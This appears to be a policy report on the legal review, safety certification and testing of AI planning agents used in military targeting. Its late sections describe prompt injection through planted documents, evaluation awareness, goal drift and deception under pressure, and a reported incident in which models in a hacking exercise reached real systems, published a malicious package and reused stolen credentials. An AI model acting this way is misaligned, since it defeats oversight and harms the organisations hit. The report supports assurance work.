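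The broad reading relies more on the word "method", which concerns how a force uses its weapons. In its 2006 guide to these reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross included in their scope how doctrine, tactics and rules of engagement direct a weapon's use. If a headquarters adopts a procedure in which software nominates targets and officers have a minute to reject each one, the procedure looks much like a method of warfare because it shapes every attack that follows, even if the software on its own isn't a means of warfare.

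The broad reading seems better for software that nominates targets or recommends weapons, at least when a force builds its procedures around it, but it doesn't extend easily to every tool that informs a staff. It would also require different tests. Reviewers usually ask whether a weapon can be aimed at a specific target and whether its effects can be limited, but software has no direct physical effects. They could instead ask how often the software mistakes civilian sites for military ones, whether it shows the age of its information, and whether the procedure leaves officers time to take the precautions the law requires. The answers would hold only for a stated use, since a tool that is acceptable for finding warships in open sea may be unacceptable for finding fighters in a city.

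### The talks at the United Nations

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as incendiary weapons. Since 2017 they have done so in a formal group of experts that works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 30 countries have called for a pre-emptive ban, which the United States does not support. In 2023 the UN secretary-general called for a binding treaty by 2026. States still have no such treaty in force after the convention's review conference that November, partly because they disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

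A treaty along the lines the experts have discussed would do little about decision support. Their 2025 draft describes an autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without a human user intervening in those tasks. Software connected directly to a launcher could be one of those components, but an agent that gives an officer a list of targets would not meet the description.

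The UN General Assembly addresses military AI in general on a separate, newer track, and passed its first resolution on the subject in December 2024. The resolution affirms that international law applies to AI in the military domain and encourages states to exchange views. The American-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024, also covers more than weapons. These two instruments have the widest scope, but neither is legally binding.

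### Four hard cases

A use of AI is weapon-relevant if its output can change what a force attacks, when, or with what. Four examples show how much wider this category is than "weapon system".

A logistics agent predicts a shortage of guided missiles, so the commander postpones an attack on a fuel depot from Tuesday night to Thursday afternoon, when civilian drivers are collecting fuel. The delay may change the number of deaths. The forecasting tool is still not part of a weapon under the directive or the narrower CSIS definition, because it neither selects nor engages targets. The House draft probably wouldn't cover it either, since the draft applies to systems "intended" to influence decisions about force and this one was bought to manage stocks. That seems right for the tool in general, but once planners start timing strikes by its forecasts, somebody should check how accurate they are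 for that purpose, and the staff should redo the estimate of harm to civilians for the new hour.

In one case, an agent reads the night's intelligence and ranks 50 possible targets by importance, and an officer approves the top 12. The directive applies only if engineers build the tool into a weapon system, which makes it a semi-autonomous function that needs testing and a legal review. Either way, the tool affects the people at the top of the list in the same way. It clearly belongs in the House draft's category of AI that supports decisions on force, and reviewing it as a method of warfare would make sense. It needs the testing that the directive requires of weapons, including trials in which an enemy plants decoys to push the wrong sites up the ranking.

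*A queued strike order.* An agent drafts an order to strike a depot and places it in a queue connected to a launcher. If an officer selected the target and the software only times the release, the weapon is semi-autonomous, because the directive expressly allows software to decide when to fire. The same is true if the agent proposed the target and an officer must approve it before anything leaves the queue. But if the agent chose the target and the order goes out at 04:00 unless someone objects, the queue and launcher together are an autonomous weapon. The officer's veto makes it "operator-supervised", which is still autonomous under the directive. Striking a depot isn't one of the exempt defensive uses, so the system needs senior approval before development and again before fielding. The same applies if engineers build in automatic release as an intended mode, even if the headquarters normally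 leaves it switched off.

*A warning summary that feeds a nuclear decision.* An agent combines satellite and radar reports into a paragraph for the officers who advise a president on a possible missile attack. The agent is less directly connected to a launcher than the other three, and the directive doesn't treat it as a weapon, but an error in its summary could do far more harm than an error in any of them.

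Existing commitments on nuclear weapons mostly concern the decision to use them, so an agent that only writes summaries complies with all three of the following. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US defence authorisation act for 2025 states as policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out the president's decisions on nuclear use. The Senate's 2027 text would bar AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Liang notes that this text leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI for nuclear targeting.

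In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to maintain human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, which could include producing a warning summary. Guidance accompanying the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum-25 of 2024 barred American agencies from using AI to remove the human from those actions. The June 2026 memorandum rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". Its public text doesn't mention nuclear weapons, although a classified annex may contain a replacement for the prohibition. The 2022 pledge is political and not legally binding.

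Even the older formula leaves a gap, because an officer who reads the agent's paragraph and passes it on counts as involved. If the agent has left out that one of the two radars reporting missiles had given a false alarm an hour earlier, her involvement won't correct the omission. To catch it, she would need to see the radar reports themselves, or hear from someone who had read them without the agent's help, in the few minutes before the president has to decide.

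## What certifying a weapon-related system requires

Several offices will have to approve a planning agent before a headquarters can rely on it, whichever legal category the agent falls into. Each office examines something different, and people easily mistake one approval for another. For example, a vendor may truthfully call its product "approved for the classified network" when nobody has checked the quality of its advice.

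### Four approvals

| Approval | Who issues it in the US system | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to run on a network | An authorising official, after a security assessment | Whether the cyber risk to the network and its data is acceptable | Whether the output is correct |
| Safety certificate | A service's safety office or weapon-safety board | Whether the equipment is safe when people use it as intended | Whether it works well, and what happens in other uses |
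| Operational test report | A service test agency; for major programmes, the Pentagon's test office adds its own assessment | How typical users performed with it in realistic conditions | Conditions outside the test, and whether to field it |
| Legal review | Military lawyers | Whether forces can use it lawfully | How often it fails, and whether a particular strike is lawful |

*Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) describes the US Army's safety certificate, for which safety staff verify, before equipment is released, that soldiers can operate it safely for its intended use and in its intended environment. Separate certificates cover whether the equipment meets its performance requirements and whether the army can support it logistically. Mutuel, who works in the army's aviation and missile safety office, warns that current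 safety requirements are probably not adapted to AI. They suit a missile, which can explode on its launcher and injure the soldiers operating it, but most of the people a planning agent could harm are far from the headquarters that uses it.

A planning agent could hold all four approvals and still cause a disaster. Suppose the security assessors find no weakness in it, and the safety office finds nothing that could injure its users. In the operational test, staff produce good plans quickly, using a no-strike list that testers update every morning. The lawyers conclude that forces can use the agent lawfully if officers verify each target. Six months later, the agent's link to the no-strike list breaks over a weekend, and the agent nominates as a target a building that became a clinic that Saturday. Each office may have done its job, but none examined what the agent does when a data feed stops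 updating.

### Claim, evidence and argument

An assurance case can expose a gap like this because the people who write it must explain why they think the evidence supports the claim. Richard and colleagues regard this argument as the weak link for agentic systems. If it is unsound, a programme can have precise claims and plenty of test data but only appear to have assurance.

Suppose engineers want to show that the agent will never present a protected site to the commander as a target. They add a filter, a short conventional program that compares each proposed target with the no-strike list and deletes any match. Their case might look like this:

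| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | No site on the no-strike list reaches the commander's shortlist |
| Test evidence | Testers planted listed sites in the data for 3,000 runs, and none reached the shortlist |
| Design evidence | A code review found no way for a target to bypass the filter |
| Operating evidence | Logs show that the filter's copy of the list is never more than ten minutes old |
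| Argument | Every target goes through the filter, the filter deletes every listed site, and the list is current |

The filter compares coordinates, and the testers planted only single buildings, each with one pair of coordinates. In use, the agent proposes a vehicle park covering several hectares as a target. A listed clinic stands inside the boundary, 90 metres from the centre point, so the filter finds no match. The claim is false even though all the evidence for it is still true, because the argument holds only if every target is a point.

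A reviewer who reads the argument might notice that assumption before the clinic is hit. The engineers can then make the filter compare outlines and test it again, or narrow the claim to single buildings and have an officer check larger targets. The revised argument would still cover only sites on the list.

### How many clean runs are enough

The 3,000 clean runs also support only a claim that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. As in the planning trials, n independent runs without a failure put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n. A claim of less than one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. Even at one failure in 10,000, a headquarters that handled 1,500 targets a day would have about one failure a week.

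Computers can do much of this work. If each run takes an hour, a hundred copies of the agent can finish 30,000 runs in under two weeks. Judging the results is harder, because although a program can check whether the agent let a listed site through, an expert has to decide whether a campaign plan is sound. At ten minutes per plan, 30,000 plans would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work for one person. A single failure raises the number of runs required to about 47,000. If the developers then correct the fault, the system is new and, strictly speaking, the testers must start again.

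Two papers from 1993 showed that measuring software reliability becomes infeasible when the required reliability is very high. One of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, considered programs such as aircraft flight controls, where the usual target was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. It also examined a popular way around the problem, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote on the output. This improves reliability as much as hoped only if the versions fail independently, and experiments had found that separately written programs often failed on the same inputs. The same objection applies to a headquarters that has three language models check one another, because the models have learned from much of the same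 text.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, shows how little assurance a clean record gives without other evidence. Under a simple assumption of no prior knowledge about a program's reliability, a program that has run for a given time without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again without a failure. After 30,000 clean runs, the planning agent would therefore have about an even chance of getting through its next 30,000, which would take 20 days at 1,500 targets a day.

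A military staff doesn't need to be as reliable as a flight-control computer, and one failure in 10,000 might be far better than people achieve. But that rate may be harder to establish by testing if the agent carries memories from one session to the next, because the test runs may not be independent.

### Grading software by control and harm

The American military's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, initially grades software by combining the severity of a possible accident with how much control the software has. For hardware, engineers combine severity with likelihood. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the standard's main text, says that method alone is not enough for software, because the chance that a program function will fail is very hard to determine and can't come from historical data.

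An accident is catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. It is critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. Marginal and negligible accidents do less harm. The numbers in the table are the resulting grades, and grade 1 requires the most work.

| Software's degree of control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
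|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: controls hazardous equipment, and nobody can intervene in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: controls such equipment but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or displays information that an operator must act on at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault-tolerant: needs someone to complete its command, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
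| Influential: informs decisions, but avoiding an accident doesn't depend on an operator's action | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Grade 5 requires no safety work once engineers have confirmed that grade. Grade 4 requires safety-specific tests. Grade 3 requires deeper safety tests and an analysis of the software's requirements and architecture. Grade 2 adds an analysis of the detailed design, and grade 1 adds an analysis of the code.

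A programme can skip these tasks, but it must then record the gap as a risk, which is rated "high" for grade 1 software. The programme manager decides whether to pay for the missing work or formally ask someone to accept the risk. The users' representative must agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk.

The standard originally contained little about civilians who might be harmed in an attack. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, describes a September 2023 change that added a definition of civilian harm and made programmes identify any requirements for reducing it. The Pentagon plan behind the change gave three examples of useful features: making a weapon safe, aborting it after launch and adjusting its explosive yield. These are all features of munitions, and none would reveal that a planning agent had nominated the wrong building.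 The standard may be revised again. By October 2024 a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in it, according to DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, and Mutuel lists AI among the subjects for the next edition.

### The same code in a higher grade

A mistaken strike can kill people, so the planning agent belongs in the catastrophic column. Its row depends on how the staff use its output.

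Suppose that in January the targeting staff prepare their own list and consult the agent's list for anything they missed. The agent is then influential, which gives it grade 3. By March they start from the agent's list instead of preparing their own, and check each entry against the original imagery, the no-strike list and the opinion of an analyst who hasn't seen the agent's reasoning. The agent now informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards, so it moves to grade 2.

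In May an offensive begins. Officers approve entries in less than a minute without opening the imagery, and approved orders go straight to the units. The independent safeguards exist in the documents but not in practice. The closest remaining category is semi-autonomous, which puts the agent in grade 1, although the developers haven't changed its code.

The semi-autonomous category suits the agent better than the influential one, because in May a bad entry does harm unless someone stops it, whereas in January someone had to adopt it first. The fit is imperfect, since the semi-autonomous category mostly concerns software that controls equipment and the agent only displays a list.

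The standard partly covers such drift. After fielding, the programme office must account for changes in users and missions as well as in software, and must have procedures for telling its safety staff about them. In practice, nobody files a notice when officers get busier, as engineers do when they change a program. The standard also discourages the easiest remedy, ordering officers to check every target. It ranks procedures and training as the least effective protection, and advises against relying on them alone when an accident could be critical or catastrophic.

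Grade 1 also requires an analysis of the code. Engineers can read the code of the filter and the orchestrator, but much of the agent's behaviour comes from the billions of learned numbers in its model, which they can't review line by line. The analysis would probably remain incomplete, and someone would have to accept a high risk.

Mutuel recommends supplementing the standard with system-theoretic process analysis, which also looks for accidents in which no component breaks. Analysts list the control actions in a system and consider four ways each could be dangerous: nobody takes it, somebody takes it when they shouldn't, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or stops too soon. For the action of cancelling a strike, they would examine problems such as a warning that reaches the headquarters in time but waits behind 200 other messages. The army tried the method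 on a family of future aircraft and used it to identify missing interfaces and develop new test cases. Mutuel still considers it only a partial solution for AI.

### Guidance written for AI

In December 2024 the Pentagon's operational test office issued Manual 5000.101 on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and in February 2025 the research directorate published a guidebook on testing AI during development. Unlike Directive 3000.09, whose testing duties cover only weapon systems, both documents address AI-enabled systems more generally. They help a programme plan its tests but don't set a maximum failure rate for a planning agent. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), which is still in use, explains how to carry out the tasks for each grade but predates the military use of large language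 models. The Government Accountability Office concluded in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) that the Pentagon needed to update its testing policies to support its own modernisation.

Britain's main policy is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers AI throughout the ministry, so officials can apply it to a planning agent without first deciding whether the agent is part of a weapon. Responsible AI Senior Officers in the ministry's organisations oversee its use. Their first public report, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), describes work on governance, risk management, training and accountability for different uses of AI. As its title suggests, much of that work is still preparatory. British programmes have the advantage of long experience in writing safety cases for military equipment.

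NATO has guidance on software safety for computers connected with munitions, and MIL-STD-882E recommends it to American programmes. But a headquarters agent may fall outside this guidance for the same reason it may fall outside the American directive. In 2023 the alliance's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI, which could apply more widely.

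### Who is left to check

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 to advise the defense secretary. The services run most of the tests, while the office reviews their plans and gives an independent judgment of the results. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office's reorganisation. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) attributes the order to a review that found redundant and non-essential functions slowing the delivery of weapons. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports a staff cut from 94 to 46. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*.

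Some duplication is likely when a service tests a weapon and a second office reviews the test. The second office is useful because the service wants the weapon and may not judge it impartially. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing of 173 weapon systems. The office lost many of the action officers who assess individual programmes. With 46 people, including administrators, it would have nearly four systems for each member of staff.

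The office's oversight is most limited for programmes on the Pentagon's fast-track acquisition route. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such programmes in February 2026, although it had received $10.6 million in 2024 to expand that oversight. The share may already have been low before the cuts, but a smaller staff will struggle to raise it.

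A second GAO review, published on 14 October 2026, looked at AI directly. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, and the auditors examined ten of them, including target recognition and agentic AI. They compared the projects with six tenets for responsible AI that the deputy defense secretary had issued in 2021, one of which calls for a testing framework with real-time monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, gives the main results of the survey:

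| Answer from the official on each project | Projects out of ten |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| The project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets | 4 |
| The official didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after fielding | 3 |

Finding risks is part of the job, so the six teams that identified them are not necessarily the worrying ones. The uncertainty about monitoring is more serious. If an agent's safety grade can rise because its users have stopped checking it, only someone monitoring the fielded system will notice. Ten projects out of 378 are too few to estimate how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage. Most of the ten had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, which come from a memo and aren't binding.

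Teams that want help may struggle to get it, because the Pentagon's responsible AI division has vacant posts that the Pentagon told the auditors it was unlikely to fill. Military Times reports that the council where officials discuss responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and that during that time four Pentagon organisations had problems that more collaboration could have eased. The Pentagon agreed to address the staffing and give the council a charter, but by 22 October it had done neither.

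### Whether general-purpose models can qualify

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West object to the order in which AI companies approach safety, a problem that more testers would not solve. Khlaaf is a safety engineer and the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the technology industry. In fields such as nuclear power, society first decides how much risk it will accept, and engineers then have to show that a system stays within that limit. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have replaced this process with vaguer tests and risk limits of their own, and have used talk of an arms race to justify lower standards. They want military systems built on general-purpose models to meet the same assurance requirements as any other defence system.

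Khlaaf's wider work gives reasons to doubt that such models can. A risk assessment needs a defined use and environment, but developers build general-purpose models to do almost anything. Safety engineers also expect to trace each requirement through the design to the code, which they cannot do with a trained model. *Mind the Gap* (2024), by Khlaaf, Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, warns that outsiders can tamper with the data commercial models learn from, and that these models give an enemy new ways to attack the military systems connected to them. It concludes that militaries may need to keep their AI entirely separate from commercial models.

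One reply is that authorities certify systems, and a system can be safer than its least reliable part. The planning agent's filter deletes any listed site the model proposes, whatever the reason for the proposal, and engineers can analyse the filter's code completely. This answers much of the objection, but only for dangers that someone can express as a rule. If the agent leaves out a report of families sheltering beside a depot, the filter can't correct the omission, because it only deletes listed sites from the agent's output.

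Another reply is that the agent should be compared with people. Only 48% of the plans that military crews drew up in the Air Force's DASH 3 experiment were viable, and nobody requires officers to prove a failure rate of one in a million. It would be perverse to reject software that makes fewer serious mistakes than the staff it assists, but the published trials haven't yet measured serious mistakes by either. A flaw in a shared model can also affect every headquarters that uses it, while a tired officer affects one headquarters for one night.

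A more modest defence is that a headquarters could restrict the model to one task, with fixed tools and data, instead of approving it for general use. That would provide the defined use that a risk assessment needs. Richard and colleagues likewise think that narrow claims can still be supported if methods for testing them mature. This seems the most promising answer, but it concedes much of Khlaaf's point, because the approval would no longer cover a general-purpose system. It would also be hard to reconcile with Hegseth's 30-day target for deploying new commercial models, since each new model would need a new assessment.

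Supporters of rapid fielding can still argue that an imperfect agent now is better than a well-tested one after the war. MIL-STD-882E allows that judgment if the responsible authority formally accepts the high risk and the users' representative agrees. But because the standard isn't a statute, the waiver board that Hegseth's AI strategy created could set it aside. A headquarters could then receive the agent without anyone having formally accepted the risk.

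## Why an agent's test results may not predict its behaviour in use

Even if a headquarters insists on every test and the planning agent passes them all, the certifying authority still has to infer that the agent will behave in a war much as it did in the tests. For most equipment, this inference is so routine that nobody writes it down. Firing 30 missiles supports a claim about the next 3,000 because the factory builds them all to one design, they change little in storage, and engineers know which conditions, such as cold or vibration, affect them. The claim depends on these assumptions, which the firings themselves don't prove.

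Richard and colleagues argue that agents weaken the equivalent assumptions, largely through the same properties that make them useful to a staff. They screened 26 public documents, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. For each practice, they identified the assumptions it relies on about the system under test, keeping only those the source stated or directly implied. This left eight assumptions, one about the people who supervise the system and seven about the system itself. They used about a dozen interviews with testers, procurement specialists, AI evaluators and policy specialists to help interpret the results.

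The team found its interviewees through personal contacts. Classified programmes may have solved problems that appear unsolved in public sources, and experienced testers know things that are never written in manuals. The team also ran no experiments. It inferred how the characteristics of agents should affect testing, and most of the literature it used predates agents. The paper therefore gives good reasons to doubt that test results predict behaviour in use, but it can't show how much an agent's behaviour in a war would differ from its behaviour in a test, or whether it would be worse. Other recent research, nearly all of it on civilian models, provides some of the missing measurements.

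### One test standing for many

Testers cannot try every input, so they sort inputs into classes that a system should treat alike and try a few from each. For example, if a program uses the same formula to compute a truck's fuel needs for every load between one and ten tonnes, testers can approve it for that whole range after a few tests, including one at each end.

Testing a sample of each type of action fails when similar-looking actions have very different consequences. Richard and colleagues describe two reassignments, one of a maintenance unit and the other of the unit screening the main attack. A tester who sorts proposals by type would put both under "unit reassignments". If she samples only the first and finds it sensible, she would pass the whole class, including the proposal that leaves the main force exposed. She could add a class for units close to the enemy, but the agent might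 then expose the same force by sending the screening unit's fuel elsewhere. She can list every unit and data feed, but not every proposal an agent could build from them, and the effect of each proposal depends on the plan and the time.

Inputs that look alike can also produce different behaviour. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes a test of 38 language models on graduate economics problems. When the researchers didn't ask for an explanation, adding a red herring to the problems cut the share of correct answers from 55% to 44%. The answers were about as stable over five rounds with the red herring as without it, so repeating the questions would not have revealed the weakness. These averages include weak models, and economics problems differ from intelligence reports. But a planning agent's inputs contain many irrelevant details, and a tester would normally treat two reports as equivalent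 if they differed only in such a detail.

Sampling also requires testers to recognise a wrong answer, using a standard they call a test oracle. For the fuel program, the oracle is simple arithmetic. But for a campaign plan there may be several good answers, experts may disagree about them, and a poor plan can succeed because the enemy makes a worse mistake.

An agent can reach a sound final plan through faulty work. Suppose it relies on a record that wrongly lists a bridge as intact, then drops that route because of flooding. The plan gets full marks, though the agent never checked the bridge and may not check the next one. To catch this error, testers have to grade every step the agent took. At a minute per step, grading 3,000 runs of 60 steps each takes 3,000 hours of expert work.

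A programme office could use another language model to grade the agent, but such judges also have weaknesses. Richard and colleagues cite a benchmark by Lù and colleagues in which no judge did well on every type of task. They also cite work by Weng, Feng and Xie in which rewording the marking instructions without altering their meaning changed the verdicts. Khalifa and colleagues found that rewriting an agent's stated reasoning, without changing its actions, could raise a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues consider these judges better suited to flagging runs for closer review than to supporting a certificate.

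### Inputs and connections that nobody can list in advance

In an ordinary test, the tester controls what the system receives. The planning agent chooses many of its own sources while it runs, which makes the results hard to interpret. Suppose testers run the port operation 100 times in calm weather and 100 times in a storm, and the storm plans are worse. The storm may have made planning harder. It may also have led the agent to replace cloudy satellite images with an old shipping register. If the logs record every source, the testers can recover part of the explanation, but they no longer have two sets of runs that differ only in the weather.

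An enemy can plant misleading text in some of the sources an agent reads. A language model receives both documents and instructions as text and doesn't reliably distinguish them, so a document can affect what the agent does as well as what it reports. Checking that a report has the right format and plausible values will not catch this.

An enemy can also make an agent fail more often than its test results predict, by looking for inputs that cause failures and reusing them. A failure rate measured on randomly chosen reports is a fair guide only to how often the agent will fail by chance. An agent that fails once in 10,000 ordinary cases might fail in most of the cases the enemy picks.

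Testers also need to know what the system connects to. Suppose the planning agent has 12 optional connections to data feeds and subagents. If each can be on or off, there are 2¹², or 4,096, configurations, and a thirteenth connection doubles the number. Testers often run only enough tests to cover every combination of settings for any two connections, which takes as few as seven tests for 12 connections. This method relies on most faults being triggered by just one or two particular settings. Richard and colleagues point out that nobody has validated this for agents, which can chain many tools together in a single run.

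A new connection may also change who is responsible for what. In another of their examples, an ally's national system joins a coalition's orchestrator and brings its own rules of engagement, classification rules and chain of authority. The certificate's list of connected systems is then out of date, though engineers may treat the change as a routine integration. That list also marked the limits of each country's responsibility.

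### Fifty steps at 99%

Repeating a trial is most informative when each repetition is an independent sample of the same process. An agent's steps build on one another, so small error rates compound. If each of 50 steps is right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and nobody corrects them, the chance of a run without any error is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

or about 61%. The result is very sensitive to the reliability of a single step.

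| Each step is right | Error-free runs of 10 steps | Of 50 steps | Of 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 60% | 8% | Almost none |
| 99% of the time | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% of the time | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Tests of single steps can easily miss the difference between 99% and 99.9% reliability. A step that is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 trials without an error, and would then look as good as one that is right 99.9% of the time.

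Real errors are not independent. Suppose the agent makes no mistakes on nine missions out of ten, but on the tenth the supply records are out of date and each step has a 10% chance of going wrong. Averaged over all missions, a step is still right 99% of the time. About 90% of 50-step runs are free of errors, compared with 61% if errors were independent, because the errors cluster in the missions with bad records, where almost every run contains at least one. Common safeguards, such as running the agent again or having three copies vote, do little good if every run reads the same records. A tester whose missions all have good records will measure a reliability of 100%.

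Agents also find and fix some of their own mistakes. If the agent corrects 80% of its errors before they matter, the effective error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of a clean 50-step run rises to about 90%. How many errors an agent corrects depends on the task. A faulty computer program often fails to run, which alerts the agent at once, but a plan that sends a convoy over a ruined bridge may show no sign of the mistake until the convoy gets there.

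Correlation between whole runs is a separate problem. If the outcomes of any two runs have a correlation of ρ, then for estimating the average failure rate n runs are worth only about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at just 0.01, perhaps because every run starts from the same stored memory, 1,000 runs are worth about 91. A tester who counts them as 1,000 will be far too confident in the result.

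Even without a long chain of steps, consistency can be much lower than ordinary accuracy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four closely related questions. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but the average fell to 86% when success had to be consistent across repeated tries and related questions. Part of this fall is arithmetic, since four independent tries at 97% would all succeed only 89% of the time. A headquarters that needs the right answer every time would likewise see a success rate below the model's single-try accuracy.

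The exam probably makes the models look less reliable than they are on typical questions, because the researchers built it from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also reports significant progress over the previous six months. The exam covers only single answers, without agents or tools. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. This is still worrying for military use, because a planning agent may have to read maps and satellite images.

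These results also make it harder to justify assessing agents the way armed forces assess officers. Armed forces rely on exams, exercises and a service record, and don't require a major to give identical answers in repeated trials. That works partly because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can plan a river crossing can almost certainly count the bridges in a photograph, so examiners don't need to test both. Models that do advanced mathematics sometimes fail to count objects in a picture, so an exam written for officers would leave out many of the questions that models get wrong.

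### Evidence that goes out of date

A certificate for ordinary software stays valid until someone changes the software. Engineers give each new version a new number, which prompts new tests. The planning agent's behaviour can change without a new version number because the agent uses notes it has saved in memory. Testers may have started every run with that memory empty, but after six weeks of a campaign it holds thousands of notes.

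Suppose a note from the first week records that enemy convoys move only at night. In the fourth week they start moving by day, and the agent stores that too. Richard and colleagues cite work by Chao and colleagues on how old and updated memories can coexist in a system that has no way to determine which is valid. If the software retrieves the outdated note, the agent may schedule its drones for the wrong half of the day. Correcting that note may not help if the collection subagent has already copied it into a summary. Some experimental evidence of such drift comes from Dabas and colleagues, whom Richard and colleagues also cite. They compared agents with and without accumulated memories and traced changes in behaviour to the memories.

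Most current monitoring would probably miss changes in an agent's behaviour as its memory builds up, because it tracks changes in the incoming data more closely than changes in what the agent does. Wiping the memory every night would keep the test results current but also remove the continuity between shifts that made the staff want an agent.

A test needs a fixed standard, such as whether the garrison is isolated within three weeks, but a good planning agent changes its intermediate goals when the situation changes. A tester can't tell from the new priorities alone whether the agent has adapted sensibly or drifted from its orders, and treating every change the same way will either penalise good judgment or miss drift. Richard and colleagues found several proposed measures of goal drift but no standard one.

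Arike and colleagues, whom the paper cites, found in experiments that agents can gradually drift from their assigned goals. In a benchmark by Li and colleagues, many leading models broke their constraints or acted deceptively when put under pressure to achieve an outcome, and newer generations were not reliably safer. An agent tested without deadlines or losses could therefore look steadier than it would be during an offensive.

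### Three sound plans that conflict

Engineers usually test parts before the whole system. The early results save work later because a part behaves inside the system much as it did when tested alone. However, a subagent's input is text that another agent has just written, and the people who tested the subagent alone never saw that text.

Testing a planning agent's subagents separately would not find conflicts that arise only when the orchestrator merges their plans. Suppose the supply subagent plans to keep a brigade west of the river until day six because the fuel is there. The strike subagent plans to destroy the only bridge on day four to trap the garrison, and the collection subagent plans to send every drone to the coast from day three to watch for ferries. Each plan is sound on its own assumptions and would pass its own test, but together they strand the brigade on the wrong bank and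 leave no drone to check whether the bridge is down.

An error can also seem more credible as several agents pass it on, if each omits some of the original uncertainty. The last agent then receives the error with no sign that it was uncertain.

Agents that are safe individually may also be unsafe as a team. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, although each model alone complied less than 3% of the time. An attacker who deliberately combines models differs from a headquarters that assembles a team of agents, but the result still shows that testers can't clear a team by clearing each agent separately.

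Testers also have to test the whole system, but results vary between runs, which limits what these tests can detect. According to Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, also cited in the paper, seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than the threshold for run-to-run noise. If testers can't tell whether a new way of organising the agents helps, they may also miss any harm it does.

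### Models that recognise a test

Testers usually assume that a system behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. But AI models may recognise an evaluation and change their behaviour, which Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) names as an important limitation of its own work. A more realistic test setup can reduce the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a setup whose records none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from records of real use. That was in April, and later models may be better at telling them apart. A military version would also have to imitate weeks of reports from a war.

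In several incidents in 2026, models made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as part of a test. In July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems during hacking exercises, and it later found a fourth. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

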